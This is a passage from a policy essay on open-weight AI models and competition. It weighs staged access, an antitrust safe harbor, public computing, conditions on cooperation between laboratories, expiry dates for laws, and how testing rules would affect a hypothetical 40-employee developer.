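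Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that developers might one day give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes, much as hospitals restrict access to medical databases. This could suit a university or a large manufacturer. It would be riskier than a monitored service because one careless or dishonest user could leak the weights.

Staged access lets an open-weight developer sell use of its model while it waits to publish the weights, but until then it must supply the chips to serve every customer. It will often have to rent them from Google, Amazon or Microsoft.

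*Position* (2025) proposes requiring frontier laboratories to release small "analog" versions of their models, which would make researchers' access less dependent on the laboratories' goodwill. A small model is less useful to an attacker and much cheaper to study. But some dangerous abilities may appear only in the full-sized model, and a small analog would not help a start-up compete with the full-sized one.

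### The safe harbor and public computing

The largest AI laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbor from antitrust law, which stops competitors from colluding, so that they can cooperate against threats such as theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, October 2026) proposes granting it only to laboratories that agree to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

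Supporters of one proposal argue that American developers now publish weights only when they choose to, so businesses, unable to plan around the next release, turn to Chinese models instead. Under the proposal, many companies could host the American models, and competition among these hosts would push prices toward the cost of computing.

A 1956 settlement between AT&T and the US government is a precedent for making a dominant company share its technology. AT&T agreed to license all its patents for free. Corrigan reports that this opened more than 7,800 patents to other companies and led to a 15% rise in later inventions outside telecommunications. Publishing a model's weights goes further than licensing a patent, which only lets a company use an invention. It gives everyone a working copy that nobody can withdraw, so the risk evaluation is essential.

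The safe harbor would improve access to one input, the models themselves, but how much would depend on how "capable" is defined. If a model two generations old counted as capable, a laboratory could keep its legal protection and give up very little. If a model failed the evaluation, the laboratory would have to publish another one or lose the protection. The plan would also leave compliance costs in place, and it could hurt small companies that train their own open-weight models, because they would have to compete with free models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

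Public computing resources would help those companies more directly. The government could build data centers or buy time on existing ones, and share the computing time among start-ups and universities. At the prices assumed earlier, ten training runs of 10²⁶ operations would cost $1.4 billion, so most of the help would probably go to smaller projects. Corrigan also wants more competition among the companies that supply computing power. Otherwise, much of the public money would go to the large cloud companies whose advantage it was supposed to reduce.

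### Cooperation between laboratories

In September 2026, Amodei asked for antitrust permission for rival laboratories to coordinate a slower pace of development. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging," according to a Law360 headline (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a "ruse."

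An agreement to slow down resembles a cartel. If two laboratories both postpone their next models by six months, each can keep selling its current model without worrying that the other will overtake it. Amodei answers that Anthropic would slow only the very best models and leave companies behind the frontier free to catch up. Customers would then wait longer for better models, but challengers, including open-weight developers, would gain ground. An agreement that also slowed the challengers would be much harder to defend.

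Other forms of cooperation threaten competition less. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, discusses joint safety testing, sharing information and pooling resources, and warns that fear of antitrust action may discourage laboratories from useful work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only those already on the market. Lawfare suggests they may have left out unreleased models because they feared more scrutiny.

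Lawyers disagree about whether this requires a new law. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to protect legitimate security work. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that several existing routes give the companies more room to coordinate than the debate suggests. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law could recognize genuine safety cooperation.

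If Congress grants an antitrust exemption, it could attach conditions that protect smaller rivals. It could have a government observer attend the meetings and require the participants to publish any safety standard they agree on. It could also require them to admit small and open-weight developers on equal terms, so that closed laboratories could not write a standard that only closed models meet. The law could forbid participants to discuss prices or jointly refuse to supply a competitor, though a cloud company could still turn away a customer on its own.

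### Expiry dates

A law with an expiry date lapses unless lawmakers renew it. Lawfare warns that many AI bills treat the technology as static and that their definitions may not fit later models. An expiry date would force lawmakers to reconsider a compute threshold before it came to cover ordinary companies. It would also limit how long a bad rule could favour incumbents, but it would not help a start-up that the rule had already bankrupted.

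Renewal would also give every company another chance to lobby, and a divided Congress might let a useful law lapse. A safer version would let only the threshold expire. If lawmakers failed to agree on a new one, the law could raise the threshold automatically and still cover the most capable models.

### A company with 40 employees

A hypothetical company has 40 employees, $20 million in yearly revenue and money from investors. It has trained a model about three months behind the best closed one and wants to publish the weights. Training took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which cost about $70 million at the prices assumed earlier. The company spends another $6 million a month.

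A strict rule might require $5 million of tests, a 90-day review and the ability to shut down every copy of the model. The tests and the wait would cost $23 million, more than the company earns in a year. If the company published the model's weights, it could not meet the shutdown requirement however much it spent.

Anthropic's June 2026 framework covers models above 10²⁵ operations only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The 40-person company would be exempt and could publish its model without a test. In July, Anthropic called for tests of all sufficiently capable models, which would probably include the small company's. The June version protects the small company better, but it would allow the kind of release that containment advocates fear.

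A capability threshold combined with public testing would be a reasonable compromise. If the government paid for the tests and had to finish them within 30 days, the company's cost would fall from $23 million to about $6 million. The company could reduce that further by selling access to the model during the review, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

If the tests found that the model added little to the danger from existing open-weight models, as with Inkling, the company could publish it a month later than planned. It would still have to compete with any free models that OpenAI and Anthropic published under the safe harbor, but it might be able to build its next model on one of them and save much of the $70 million.

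If the tests instead showed that the model gave substantial new help to someone planning a biological attack, the company would have to keep the weights private and sell the model as a monitored service. Running 20 copies would cost about $12 million a year, more than half the company's revenue, if the model needed as many chips as Kimi K3. Public computing resources could cover part of that cost if their rules allowed commercial use. Conditions on cooperation would stop the cloud companies from jointly refusing to rent chips to the company.

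The company could also try to remove the dangerous knowledge. Thinking Machines points to early evidence that leaving certain documents out of the training data weakens a model's dangerous abilities without harming unrelated ones, though a capable model might infer the missing information. Removing the knowledge from a finished model could mean paying for most of the training again. Public testers could help more by examining a small trial version before the company spent the $70 million.

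A later review could allow the release once other models had made the same help widely available or defenders had caught up, but by then few customers might want the model. In the meantime, a closed laboratory could have sold an equally dangerous model, as long as its filters worked. None of the eight designs removes this advantage, because the rule prevents the danger by stopping publication, and publishing was how the small company competed.
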